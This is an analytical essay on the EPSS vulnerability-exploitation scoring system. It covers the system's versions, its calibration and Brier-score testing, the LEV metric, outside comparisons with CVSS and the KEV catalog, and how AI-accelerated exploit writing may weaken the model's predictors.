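To find out what drives the scores, Jacobs and colleagues used a standard technique called SHAP, which splits each score into a starting value and a contribution from every feature. They then ranked the features by the average size of their contributions. The most influential feature was the number of references in the CVE entry. The phrases "remote attackers" and "code execution" came next, followed by the presence of exploit code in Exploit-DB. Among groups of features, published exploit code contributed most. Most of the 1,477 features contributed very little.

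Remote access and code execution are close to what analysts already record in a CVSS assessment, so part of EPSS's advantage comes from weighting this kind of information according to records of attacks.

The number of references in a CVE entry is a different sort of predictor, because the links don't cause attacks. They accumulate when vendors, researchers and journalists pay attention to a flaw, and attackers tend to be interested in the same flaws. The count helps predict exploitation only while that connection lasts. The connection would weaken if, for example, a change in how people fill in CVE entries added links to every flaw.

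### Five versions

FIRST set up a working group for EPSS in the spring of 2020 and began publishing daily scores in January 2021. Version 1 estimated the probability that a vulnerability would be exploited within 12 months of its publication. Jacobs and colleagues chose that window in 2019 because it was the only one shared by all their sources of attack data. It also fit the time companies took to fix their flaws, 75% of which they fixed within 392 days.

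Even this small model did much better than CVSS. In a test on later vulnerabilities, fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more required 2,773 fixes, while the model reached the same coverage with 1,091. Much of the benefit therefore came from using attack records at all, before the developers added a thousand more features.

The 12-month window caused two problems. Companies have many vulnerabilities that are more than a year old, and an estimate for the first year after publication doesn't help with those. The developers also had to wait a full year before they could use a new vulnerability for training. Cyentia's *EPSS version 2 is out!* (2022) also reports that most companies wanted somebody else to score their vulnerabilities, though the developers had expected them to do it themselves in a spreadsheet.

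Version 2 of EPSS, released in February 2022, centralized all data collection and scoring and switched to estimating the probability of exploitation in the next 30 days, which matches a typical patching cycle. Central scoring removed the need to keep the model small, so the developers increased the number of features from 16 to more than 1,100. But companies can no longer use EPSS to score flaws that aren't public.

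Cyentia found that reaching about 51% coverage meant fixing 253 of every 1,000 flaws with CVSS, 93 with EPSS version 1 and 47 with EPSS version 2. The comparison is rough because each system was measured on the flaws it had scores for.

For version 3, the working group wanted fewer false alarms. The developers recruited more organisations to share attack data and added features to the model. On the December 2022 data, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.429 for version 2 to 0.779 for version 3.

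Over the next two years, version 3 became slightly less accurate. Version 4, released in March 2025, added records of malware and detections from software on individual computers. The earlier records had come mostly from network sensors. With the wider data, Empirical Security, which now trains the model, reported attacks on about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month. Version 4 also drew on hundreds of websites that discuss vulnerabilities, and took CVSS scores from other providers where NVD had none.

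FIRST began publishing version 5 of EPSS on June 15, 2026. On data from May 4, 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514, while a random ranking would have scored about 0.025. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* credits the improvement to better modelling, better recognition of exploit code, and adjustments that bring the probabilities closer to observed frequencies.

The later score and version 3's 0.779 come from different tests, so the drop does not show that EPSS has become worse. By the later test, the CVE list had grown from 192,000 vulnerabilities to more than 318,000, and the attack records came from different sources. The base rate had also fallen, from about 4% in December 2022 to about 2.5%, judging by the score for a random ranking.

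A lower base rate reduces efficiency even if the model is just as good at separating exploited flaws from the rest. Suppose a rule selects 80% of the flaws that attackers will exploit and 2% of those they won't. Its efficiency is 62.5% at a base rate of 4% but falls to 51% at 2.5%, because it selects fewer exploited flaws and nearly the same number of false alarms.

Two versions of EPSS can be compared fairly only on the same data from the same date, and even then the older version may do worse partly because of its age. Martinuz and Ceravolo found the same model identifier, dated March 14, 2025, in every daily file they used from 2025 and early 2026. Version 4 was therefore over a year old when Empirical Security compared it with a newly trained version 5. Some of the 23% improvement probably comes from fresher training data.

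### What the project needed

Whether anyone could build an equivalent for AI misuse depends on what made EPSS possible. It had six requirements.

1. Many similar cases. The CVE list supplies hundreds of thousands of flaws, described in much the same way. In 2019 Jacobs and colleagues had to leave out every flaw without a CVE identifier, because their sources had no other common way to refer to it.

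2. An event that people can count. A sensor can register an attempt to exploit a given flaw without anyone judging the attacker's intentions or the damage. The event also has to be frequent. The 921 exploited flaws in the first study were enough to fit 16 features, but a model with more than a thousand needs far more.

3. Shared sensor data. Security companies guard their attack records closely, and no single company sees most attacks. The project persuaded competitors to contribute, and by 2024 Cyentia could list eight contributors, itself included. The scores are public but the records behind them are not, so outsiders can use EPSS without being able to rebuild it.

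4. A short window. The developers can check a 30-day forecast a month later, and they get a new one for every published flaw each day. With the original 12-month window, a mistake could have taken a year to show up.

5. Regular retraining. Attackers and software change, and in 2019 Jacobs and colleagues already expected the model to get worse with time. Daily updates to the features don't solve this, because the weights stay the same until the developers train a new version, which they have done every one to two years.

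6. An institution to run it. FIRST hosts the scores and the working group, which had more than 170 members by 2023. Cyentia and later Empirical Security did the training. Empirical Security describes a calibrated forecast as expensive to build, yet anyone can download EPSS for free, and more than 100 vendors use the company's models. The company earns money from support contracts and from products with more frequent updates.

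## Calibration and how it is tested

A company deciding which flaws to patch first needs a score that ranks them correctly, a property called discrimination. To decide whether a patch is worth its cost, the company also needs the probabilities themselves to be right, which is called calibration. A forecaster can have either property without the other.

Suppose a list of 1,000 flaws is divided into three groups, and attackers exploit 40 of the flaws next month. Three forecasters each state the probability that attackers will exploit each flaw that month.

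| Group | Flaws | Exploited | Share exploited | Calibrated forecaster | Base-rate forecaster | Doubling forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obscure | 800 | 8 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Ordinary | 150 | 12 | 8% | 8% | 4% | 16% |
| Popular | 50 | 20 | 40% | 40% | 4% | 80% |

The base-rate forecaster gives every flaw a 4% chance of being exploited. Attackers exploit 4% of the flaws, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for choosing what to patch. The doubling forecaster ranks the groups correctly, so it gets the same precision-recall area as the calibrated forecaster, but attackers exploit only half as many flaws as the doubled probabilities imply.

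Doubling the probabilities matters when a company uses them to decide what to patch. Say an exploited flaw costs the company $50,000 and a patch costs $700. The expected loss from an obscure flaw is $500, so patching it isn't worthwhile. The doubling forecaster puts the expected loss at $1,000, and a company that believed this would spend $560,000 patching the 800 obscure flaws to prevent an expected $400,000 of losses.

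In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) say the goal of forecasting is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. For a yes-or-no event, a sharp forecast is one close to 0% or 100%. They point out that base-rate forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness.

Calibration is also a property of a set of forecasts. The base-rate forecaster is calibrated over all 1,000 flaws, but its forecasts for the obscure ones are four times too high. Similarly, a model could be calibrated over the whole CVE list and still be wrong about the products that one company uses.

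### Refuting a probability

Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* argues that nobody can measure a forecast's accuracy from a single event. People tend to say that EPSS failed when attackers exploit a flaw it had scored low, but a 2% probability means that attackers should exploit about one in fifty such flaws, and the exploited flaw could be that one. A single event can refute a forecast only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%.

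Many outcomes together can show that a probability was wrong, even when no single outcome can. The doubling forecaster gave each of 50 flaws an 80% chance of being exploited, which implies about 40 exploited flaws, but attackers exploited only 20. If the 80% were correct and attacks on different flaws were independent, the chance of 20 or fewer exploited flaws would be less than one in a billion, so the 80% was wrong.

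The evidence against the doubled forecast of 2% is much weaker, even though this group had 16 times as many forecasts, because small probabilities produce few events to count. A 2% forecast implies that attackers would exploit 16 of the 800 flaws. They exploited 8, and a count that low would occur by chance about one time in 50 if the forecast were right.

### The calibration plot

A calibration plot applies this check across the whole range of probabilities. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots one point for each bin. The horizontal position is the average stated probability, and the vertical position is the share of cases in which the event happened. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, except for chance variation.

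The doubling forecaster's stated probabilities of 2%, 16% and 80% correspond to observed frequencies of 1%, 8% and 40%, so its points fall on a line half as steep as the diagonal. The base-rate forecaster's single point, at 4% stated and 4% observed, is on the diagonal. The plot therefore shows calibration, but it reflects discrimination only in that a better forecaster's points are more spread out.

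The choice of bins can change how a calibration plot looks. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) shows this by plotting one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins. The paper proposes a method that removes the need to choose bins and adds bands showing how far the curve could be from the diagonal by chance. The bands are useful because a bin with few forecasts can land far from the diagonal even when the forecasts are well calibrated.

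### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, condenses a set of forecasts into one number:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 requires saying 100% for every event that happens and 0% for every one that doesn't.

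In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, the analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability and finds the share of each group in which the event happened.

- Reliability is the average of (stated probability − group's share)². It measures miscalibration, so despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average of (group's share − base rate)². It measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones.
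- Uncertainty is base rate × (1 − base rate). It depends only on the events, and the forecaster can't change it.

Each average counts every forecast once, so large groups weigh more. For the doubling forecaster:

Reliability = (800 × 0.01² + 150 × 0.08² + 50 × 0.40²) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0090

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated | 0 | 0.0074 | 0.0384 | 0.0310 |
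| Base-rate | 0 | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.0384 |
| Doubling | 0.0090 | 0.0074 | 0.0384 | 0.0400 |

The doubling forecaster scores worst, behind even the base-rate forecaster, who knows nothing about individual flaws, but the doubling forecaster is easier to correct. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the reliability term equals the improvement from replacing each stated probability with the share observed in its group. Here that means halving every number, which turns the doubling forecaster into the calibrated one and lowers the score from 0.0400 to 0.0310. This correction can't help the base-rate forecaster, who gives every flaw the same probability. Recalibration also requires a record of outcomes from which to calculate the observed shares.

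### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A forecaster who knows how the scoring works might try to improve their score by stating probabilities they don't believe. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by doing this, and strictly proper if doing it always gives them a worse expected score.

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The event happens with probability q and costs (1 − p)². Otherwise the cost is p². The expected score is therefore:

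q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the squared term is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 10% expects to score 0.09 by reporting 10%, and 0.10 by reporting either 0% or 20%.

Other reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y instead of its square, a forecaster who believes 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 10% and 0.10 for saying 0%. Forecasters would then minimize their expected penalty by saying 0% for every event they consider less likely than not, which includes nearly all the events in a safety evaluation.

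The Brier score has a similar but milder weakness. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) discusses an event with a true probability of 10%. A model that predicts 0% has an expected score of 0.100, and a model that predicts 25% has 0.1125, so the model that rules the event out scores better. Anyone guarding against a damaging attack would probably prefer the model that predicts 25%. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, gives an infinite penalty to a 0% forecast if the event happens.

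### The results for EPSS

Jacobs and colleagues tested the calibration of EPSS version 3 on its forecasts for December 2022. They found a Brier score of 0.0162, which they call "objectively very low". They also drew a calibration plot and judged by eye that the line closely followed the diagonal.

The raw score needs a comparison. About 4% of the published vulnerabilities had recorded attacks that month, so someone who said 4% for every flaw would have scored 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038. Saying 0% for every flaw would have scored 0.04. Meteorologists make this comparison with a skill score, which is 0 for a forecast no better than the reference and 1 for a perfect one:

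Skill = 1 − 0.0162 ÷ 0.0384 = 0.58

EPSS's error was therefore 58% lower than the error from always predicting the base rate. This is a good result, though less striking than the raw error of 0.0162 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The comparison matters even more for rarer events. New KEV entries had a base rate of 0.10% in Martinuz and Ceravolo's sample. Someone who knew nothing about any individual flaw could give every flaw a probability of 0.1% and get a Brier score of 0.001, far below EPSS's 0.0162. Hoessly warns against comparing Brier scores across datasets for this reason.

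The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination and the base rate, as can be seen in Murphy's decomposition, so Jacobs and colleagues are also wrong to describe it as a measure of calibration, with 0 as perfectly calibrated and 1 as perfectly uncalibrated. The score does limit miscalibration, because resolution can't exceed uncertainty and the reliability term therefore can't exceed the Brier score. But a reliability term at that limit, 0.0162, would correspond to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between stated and observed frequencies, three times the base rate, so the Brier score alone doesn't establish that EPSS is calibrated.

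The plot is good evidence for the high scores and weaker evidence for the low ones. Only 7.3% of the flaws scored 8.8% or more, so the other 93% fall in the left-hand tenth of the plot. Based on the published coverage, about 1,400 of these roughly 178,000 low-scoring flaws, or 0.8%, had recorded attacks. If EPSS had given them an average score of 1.6%, that would have been double the recorded rate, but the difference would be too small to see on an axis that runs to 100%.

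The test also compared the forecasts with data from the same kinds of sensors that supplied the training labels. It shows that those sensors record an attempt on about one in ten of the flaws to which EPSS assigns a 10% probability. If the sensors missed half of the flaws that attackers used, the plot would still follow the diagonal, but the true frequencies would be twice the forecast probabilities. The forecasts could also be too high, because the sensor data don't distinguish criminals' attacks from researchers' tests.

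A calibration result also becomes outdated as attackers change. Version 4 used broader attack records, which changed the event that the probability refers to. Empirical Security reports that it refined the calibration of version 5, but the figures in its announcement measure only ranking, so they would be the same if every probability were half as high.

### Combining flaws

Calibrated probabilities allow calculations that severity ratings don't. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of calculating how likely attackers are to exploit at least one of the flaws on a machine. That probability is 1 minus the chance that they exploit none.

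Suppose a server has four flaws with EPSS scores of 10%, 5%, 3% and 2%.

Probability of at least one = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) = 18.7%

No comparable calculation exists for a server with one Critical, two High and one Medium flaw. Adding up their CVSS scores wouldn't give the probability or the size of anything.

EPSS counts attempts anywhere, so 18.7% is the chance that some sensor records an attempt on at least one of these four flaws, not the chance that attackers target this server.

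Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the events are independent, as FIRST's *What is EPSS?* acknowledges. Attacks often aren't independent. If someone releases a tool that exploits several flaws in the same product, attempts on all of them may begin together. For a company with 100 flaws at 1% each, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 63% if the flaws are independent, but 1% if attackers always exploit either all 100 or none. The expected number of exploited flaws is one in both cases, because it is the sum of the probabilities whether or not the flaws are independent. The expected number is therefore more reliable for a company that can't judge how closely its flaws are linked.

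The same calculation magnifies small calibration errors. If the true probability for each of the 100 flaws is 0.5% instead of 1%, the answer assuming independence falls from 63% to 39%. Both per-flaw probabilities are at the low end of the scale, where the calibration plot for version 3 is least informative.

### Compounding scores over time

*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, uses the same arithmetic to estimate the probability that someone has already observed a flaw being exploited. This metric, LEV, could help maintainers of lists such as the KEV catalog find exploited flaws they have missed.

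LEV splits the time since a flaw's first EPSS score into 30-day windows and takes the score from the first day of each:

LEV = 1 − (1 − EPSS₁) × (1 − EPSS₂) × … × (1 − EPSSₙ)

If the last window is shorter than 30 days, its score shrinks in proportion. One of their examples is CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin called SupportCandy. Over 20 windows, its EPSS score started at zero, peaked at 16% and then stayed around 5%. No single score looked urgent, but together they compound to a LEV of 70%.

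Mell and Spring present LEV as a lower bound. They argue that EPSS gives too low a score to flaws that attackers have already used, because it doesn't take past attacks as an input. But LEV's formula requires the chance of an attack in each window given no earlier attack. For flaws without earlier attacks, a calibrated score that ignores history is likely to be too high, because its average includes similar flaws that attackers use all the time.

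If EPSS scores 100 flaws at 10% each, and attackers exploit the same ten every month and never the other 90, the scores are perfectly calibrated every month. But after 12 months, LEV would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, for each flaw, which implies about 72 exploited flaws when the true number is still ten. Real attacks are less regular, but Cyentia found that most flaws attacked in a given month had been attacked before.

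The totals also suggest that LEV can overestimate exploitation. The LEV probabilities for all 273,979 vulnerabilities in January 2025 added up to an expected 39,925 with observed exploitation. The EPSS project's own records contained 13,807 exploited vulnerabilities in May 2024, about a third as many. Part of the gap probably arises because the formula treats EPSS version 1 scores, which covered 12 months, as covering 30 days. Mell and Spring warn that the older data has more errors. When they used only vulnerabilities published since version 3 came out, the expected total was 1,006 of 66,125, or 1.5%.

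"Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities" acknowledges most of the LEV metric's limits. The metric's margin of error is unknown, and a wrong assumption of independence could amplify small errors in the EPSS scores. If EPSS ranks flaws correctly but its probabilities are all too high, LEV will be too high as well. The paper suggests checking the flaws with a LEV above 99.99%. If many more than one in 10,000 of them turn out not to have been exploited, and nothing else explains the excess, the scores need lowering.

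LEV is also a poor substitute for a list of known exploited flaws. Even a list of every flaw with a LEV above 10% covered less than 60% of the KEV catalog. Mell and Spring attribute this to the huge number of low-probability flaws, some of which attackers will exploit, though the scores can't be used to tell which. Several hundred flaws had a LEV close to 100%, but many of them were missing from the lists of known exploited flaws that Mell and Spring checked. Those lists may be incomplete, or LEV may be wrong. No public dataset was good enough to test this, so NIST asked companies for records of when each flaw was first exploited.

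## What EPSS leaves out and how it fares in outside tests

The shortage of public exploitation records also makes EPSS hard to check. Outsiders can't see the project's attack records, so they usually test the scores against the KEV catalog instead. The fairness of this test depends on which event the EPSS probability refers to.

### The event behind the probability

The website for EPSS version 2 defined the score as the probability of a software vulnerability being "exploited in the wild". Jonathan Spring examined this definition phrase by phrase for CERT/CC (2022) and called it misleading and wrong. He thought its phrases meant something much narrower than they suggested.

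| Phrase | What it meant in version 2, according to Spring |
| --- | --- |
| Software vulnerability | A CVE entry in NVD with version 3 CVSS categories |
| Exploited | A detection signature fired on an attempt over the network |
| In the wild | On the network of an organisation that shares data through AlienVault or Fortinet |
| In the next 30 days | The window that the developers chose for training |

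Detection systems recognise attacks on a particular flaw by its signature, a pattern that someone has to write. Spring estimated that about 10% of CVE entries have one. Attackers could have exploited any of the other 90% without the attacks appearing in the EPSS records.

The base rate is therefore a minimum. By the end of 2022, the project had recorded attacks on 6.4% of published flaws. If only about 10% had signatures, the sensors had picked up attacks on nearly two thirds of the flaws they could detect. The share of all flaws that attackers use is probably lower than two thirds, since security companies have reason to write signatures for the flaws they expect attackers to target. Empirical Security says of its own records, which cover more than 18,000 exploited flaws, that a lack of observed activity only means that the company didn't see any.

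Signatures also reflect the customers who pay for them. Spring guessed that the typical contributor was a midsize North American business with English-speaking staff, Microsoft computers, mail servers and databases. He expected the signatures to serve a similar company much better than a random selection would, but thought they could do worse than random for a very different organisation.

Spring co-wrote SSVC, CERT/CC's alternative to CVSS, so he had an interest in the matter. He had also belonged to the EPSS working group since it began. The EPSS developers had made some of the same points. In 2019 Jacobs and colleagues wrote that they could miss attacks for which nobody had written a signature, or attacks on networks they couldn't see.

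### What later versions changed

The developers have dealt with several of Spring's complaints. Empirical Security's *EPSS Model* now describes the predicted event as exploitation activity "being observed", which is more accurate. More organisations now share attack data, and Cyentia's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* names F5, Efflux and Cisco among them. Version 4 uses wider records, so a flaw no longer needs a network signature to count as exploited. Version 5 scores every published CVE entry, whether or not NVD has rated it.

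The bias toward attacks on ordinary office networks is probably smaller now, but it hasn't gone away. Spring warned against relying on EPSS to protect operational technology, meaning the computers that control industrial equipment. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, applied several scores to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network that attackers hit in 2015. The EPSS scores for this kind of equipment were so low that the researchers stretched them from 30 days to a year:

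one-year probability = 1 − (1 − EPSS)^(365/30)

A score of 0.1% becomes 1.2%. Like LEV, the formula treats the months as independent, and it also assumes that the score never changes.

Hellsten and colleagues attribute the low scores to attackers' motives, since criminals can't easily make money from a substation. If attacks on substations are rare for that reason, the low scores are correct. But the scores would also be low if such attacks were common and the sensors were somewhere else. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, and a grid operator also has to worry about attackers who aren't after money.

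The data and the model are still closed. In 2022 only a few people could see them, and Spring, a member of the working group, had no more access than a visitor to the website. He also worried that the volunteers might stop, or start charging FIRST for the data. Empirical Security's long-term support makes this less likely, but it also makes EPSS depend heavily on one company.

EPSS also depends on CVE identifiers, so it can't score misconfigured systems, which never get one, or a flaw that a vendor is quietly fixing before publication. It can miss public flaws too. On October 5, 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 identifiers that were already in public use but had no entry in the CVE list. The problem could grow as people use AI to write small, single-use programs. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, relays a forecast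 that many flaws in such programs will never enter a formal registry.

### Exploited flaws with low scores

EPSS did poorly in its best-known outside test. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) took all 1,226 flaws then in the KEV catalog and looked up their EPSS scores at the start of each month from May 2021 to December 2024. For each flaw, they kept the highest score from before CISA listed it. Only 244 flaws (19.9%) had reached 50%, and 102 (8.3%) had reached 90%. Another 275 (22.4%) had no score before they were listed.

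Part of this comes from the test's design. If a flaw became public and entered the catalog between two monthly snapshots, it counts as unscored even if EPSS scored it in the meantime. A score that rose sharply a week before the listing doesn't count either. Of the 951 flaws that had a score, 26% had a score of at least 50%. The test also mixes three versions of EPSS, the first of which forecast exploitation over a whole year.

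The 50% cut-off matters more, because a company using version 3 needed a cut-off of only 8.8% to match the coverage of patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. Many of the flaws that never reached 50% may therefore have scored high enough for a sensible company to patch them.

Koscinski and colleagues also found that CVSS gave exploited flaws higher scores than EPSS did. They looked at 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024, of which 13 were in the KEV catalog. Twelve of the 13 had CVSS scores of 7 or more. On July 9, 2024, nine had EPSS scores below 10%, one scored between 70% and 80%, and three had no EPSS score. But the three highest CVSS bands held more than half of the 600 flaws, while the three highest occupied EPSS bands held four. Selecting more than half of the flaws ought to catch most of the exploited ones, so this comparison is weak evidence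 of which score ranks flaws better.

Jay Jacobs of Empirical Security, one of the creators of EPSS, argues that a single miss can't refute a probability. He asks anyone who claims to do better than EPSS for their true and false positive rates. A study of 1,226 flaws covers much more than a single miss, but all of those flaws were exploited, so it can't show whether the low probabilities were wrong.

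The low scores could all have been right. Suppose EPSS is perfectly calibrated and gives 9,900 flaws a 1% chance of exploitation and 100 flaws a 60% chance. Attackers would exploit about 99 flaws from the first group and 60 from the second. About 62% of the exploited flaws would then have a score of 1%, because so many flaws had that score.

This defends the model, but a company that patches only flaws scored above 50% would still miss those 99. The company could lower its cut-off, but in this example the next step down means patching everything. In practice, people often turn the probabilities back into tiers and then read "low" as "safe". *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) includes a script for security teams that labels every score below 10% "low". The script would have given that label to nine of the 13 exploited Microsoft flaws.

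Jacobs's argument also has a gap, because scores that are calibrated over the whole CVE list can still be too low for one kind of flaw. In his post for Cyentia, he says the KEV entries with low scores are more likely to need local access or existing privileges, and more likely to lack published exploit code. Sensors that monitor network traffic are bad at detecting local attacks, so a model trained on their records would give local flaws low scores even if attackers used them often.

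Spring thought a mismatch between EPSS and the catalog doesn't prove either one wrong, because attackers may treat the organisations CISA serves differently from the customers of Fortinet and AlienVault. If so, a company has to work out which group it resembles more. He advised companies to measure how often EPSS misses flaws that matter to them, but few are likely to have the records to do it.

Two smaller checks illustrate how much the date of the score matters. SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025) looked at 245 flaws that CISA listed in 2025, using the scores available when a defender would have had to decide. About 83% had a score, a third scored at least 1% and a fifth at least 10%. These numbers are rough, because the post gives little detail about its method and elsewhere implies that half of the flaws, not a fifth, would meet a 10% cut-off. In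 Risk Based Prioritization's *EPSS and CISA KEV*, by contrast, only 13 of 98 flaws that security agencies had named as routinely exploited scored 10% or less, and most scored close to 100%. But these attacks were already notorious, and publicity raises the score, so the current score of a famous flaw mostly reflects what was learned after it was exploited.

### A comparison at equal effort

Martinuz and Ceravolo avoided most of these problems. They reconstructed each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication, used each system to select the same number of flaws, and counted how many of those CISA listed over the next 180 days. They excluded flaws that were already in the catalog. Selecting 5% of the flaws meant choosing 1,919 with each system from the 2025 group, published from March 17 to December 31, and 758 from the first quarter of 2026.

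| Group | Age of flaw | Budget | Later KEV entries | EPSS caught | CVSS caught | CVSS range across ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 30 days | 1% | 40 | 8 | 5 | 3–9 |
| 2025 | 30 days | 5% | 40 | 16 | 5 | 3–9 |
| 2025 | 30 days | 10% | 40 | 20 | 9 | 3–9 |
| 2025 | 7 days | 5% | 60 | 23 | 14 | 8–21 |
| Early 2026 | 30 days | 1% | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Early 2026 | 30 days | 5% | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1–5 |
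| Early 2026 | 30 days | 10% | 11 | 3 | 5 | 1–5 |
| Early 2026 | 7 days | 5% | 16 | 6 | 5 | 1–6 |

The last column is included because CVSS scores alone can't determine which flaws make the list. In early 2026, 169 flaws scored above 9.8 and another 1,434 scored exactly 9.8, but only 589 places remained for them. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places from the oldest publication date onward and ran out partway through February 11. Four of the tied flaws later entered the KEV catalog, and three of them were published early enough to make the list. Picking randomly among the tied flaws would have given CVSS 2.6 catches on average instead of 4. Its one-point win at the 5% budget is therefore partly due to chance in the publication dates.

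In 2025 the tie was even larger, with 3,743 flaws for 1,678 places. If the CVSS selection had included every tied flaw that later entered the catalog, it would still have caught only 9, against 16 for EPSS.

The counts are small, especially for 2026. In the 2025 group, EPSS alone caught 14 flaws, CVSS alone caught 3, and both caught 2. If the two systems were equally good and the flaws were independent, a split this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time. Martinuz and Ceravolo didn't run such tests because flaws in related products aren't independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. In early 2026 the split was 1 to 2, which doesn't favor either system. The 2026 result also doesn't show that EPSS got worse, since a system that catches 40% of such flaws on average would catch three or fewer out of 11 about 30% of the time.

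EPSS thus did better than CVSS in the larger group, but much worse than in its developers' tests. In those tests, version 3 covered 82% of the attacked flaws at 7.3% effort, with attacks identified from the sensors' own records. Here, version 4 caught half of the later KEV entries at 10% effort. The lower figure is unsurprising, since this test uses recent flaws, most with no history of attacks, and the model wasn't trained to predict KEV entries. This test is also closer to the situation of a defender looking at last month's disclosures.

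The ranking still carried a lot of information. CISA later listed 0.83% of the flaws that EPSS selected at the 5% budget in 2025 and 0.07% of those that EPSS left out, a ratio of nearly 13. The same ratio for CVSS was less than 3. But neither EPSS nor CVSS selected 21 of the 40 flaws that CISA listed.

The excluded flaws are a problem for any monthly forecast. By the end of day 30, CISA had listed 92 flaws from the 2025 group, 70 of them by the end of the first week. It listed the 40 in the test over the following 180 days. A defender who waits a month for the score to settle therefore misses most of the flaws that CISA will list.

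Since a KEV listing isn't the event that EPSS forecasts, Martinuz and Ceravolo tested the ranking of the scores and not their calibration.

### Ageing models and adapting attackers

EPSS's predictions get worse between releases because its weights stay fixed. Version 3 declined only slightly and still easily beat version 2 after two years, according to Jacobs's 2025 post for Empirical Security, though he gave no figures.

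Some of this ageing comes from the input data. When the developers built version 4, they dropped a few data sources that had stopped updating. The meaning of an input can also change without any change to EPSS. In April 2026, as Martinuz and Ceravolo note, NIST said it would no longer routinely add its own CVSS score to a flaw when the organisation that registered the flaw had provided one. Since raters disagree, the categories that EPSS takes as inputs may no longer mean quite what they did in the training data.

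Attackers could also react to the scores. Jacobs and colleagues considered two ways, manipulating the model's inputs and switching to flaws with low scores.

Some inputs are easy to manipulate. Version 3 counted mentions of a flaw on Twitter without filtering out bots, and anyone can put exploit code on GitHub. An attacker could use either to raise the scores of harmless flaws and waste defenders' time. Fake tweets would probably have little effect, because most features contribute very little to the score. Lowering a score is harder, since an attacker can't change the vendor, the type of weakness or the links that other people have added. An attacker can help keep a score low by keeping exploit code private and hitting few targets, but careful attackers did that long before EPSS existed.

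Attackers would have reason to switch to low-scored flaws if many companies patched strictly by EPSS. Netzer (2026), in *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, suggests that some attackers may already take advantage of slow-moving scores, but gives no example. If many attackers did this, the sensors would record the attacks and the next version of EPSS would be trained on them, though that version may be a year or two away. A small group that attacked a few chosen targets would go unrecorded, so retraining would not correct the scores and the group could keep exploiting the weakness.

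### AI and the speed of exploitation

On April 10, 2026, in the week it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model strong at finding and exploiting flaws, Anthropic published *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*. The guide advises defenders to patch everything in the KEV catalog immediately, then everything above an EPSS threshold of their choice. It also advises them to plan for ten times as many findings, and warns that exploits can appear within hours of a patch because AI models are good at working backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes.

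Martinuz and Ceravolo's test fits the second step of this advice because they had removed the flaws already in the catalog. A team that followed the advice with a 5% budget would have caught 40% of the later listings in the 2025 group and 27% in early 2026. EPSS did better than CVSS in 2025, but it can't be the only protection for flaws outside the catalog. Anthropic's other recommendations, such as automatic patching and limiting what an intruder can reach, don't depend on predicting which flaws will be exploited.

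The public EPSS score may be slow to reflect new attacks because it doesn't use live attack data. Netzer, whose employer Nucleus sells a rival threat rating, followed 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA listed between October 2025 and March 2026. The median score movement was 121 times larger after the listing than before it. All 22 scores rose two days after the listing, and that day accounted for 54% of all the movement. At least eight of the flaws were under attack before CISA listed them.

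The jump is weaker evidence against EPSS than it looks, because a KEV listing is one of the inputs to EPSS and scores are meant to rise soon after one. Netzer's sample is also small, and there are counterexamples, such as CVE-2025-68613, whose score jumped more than seven weeks before CISA listed it. Still, the study supports the conclusion that EPSS gave little warning before the listing for most of these flaws.

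AI might also change which flaws attackers use, and faster updates would do less to fix this. Published exploit code contributes more to version 3's scores than any other group of features, presumably in part because writing an exploit takes skill and time, so attackers prefer flaws that already have one. If an AI agent can write an exploit for nearly any flaw with little effort, published code will matter less, and attackers who generate their own exploits have no need to publish them.

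*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) offers some evidence that triggering published flaws is getting cheap. A team of AI agents triggered 67.8% of 603 flaws, at an average cost of $1.50 each. The success rate was close to 68% whether a flaw's EPSS or CVSS score was high or low.

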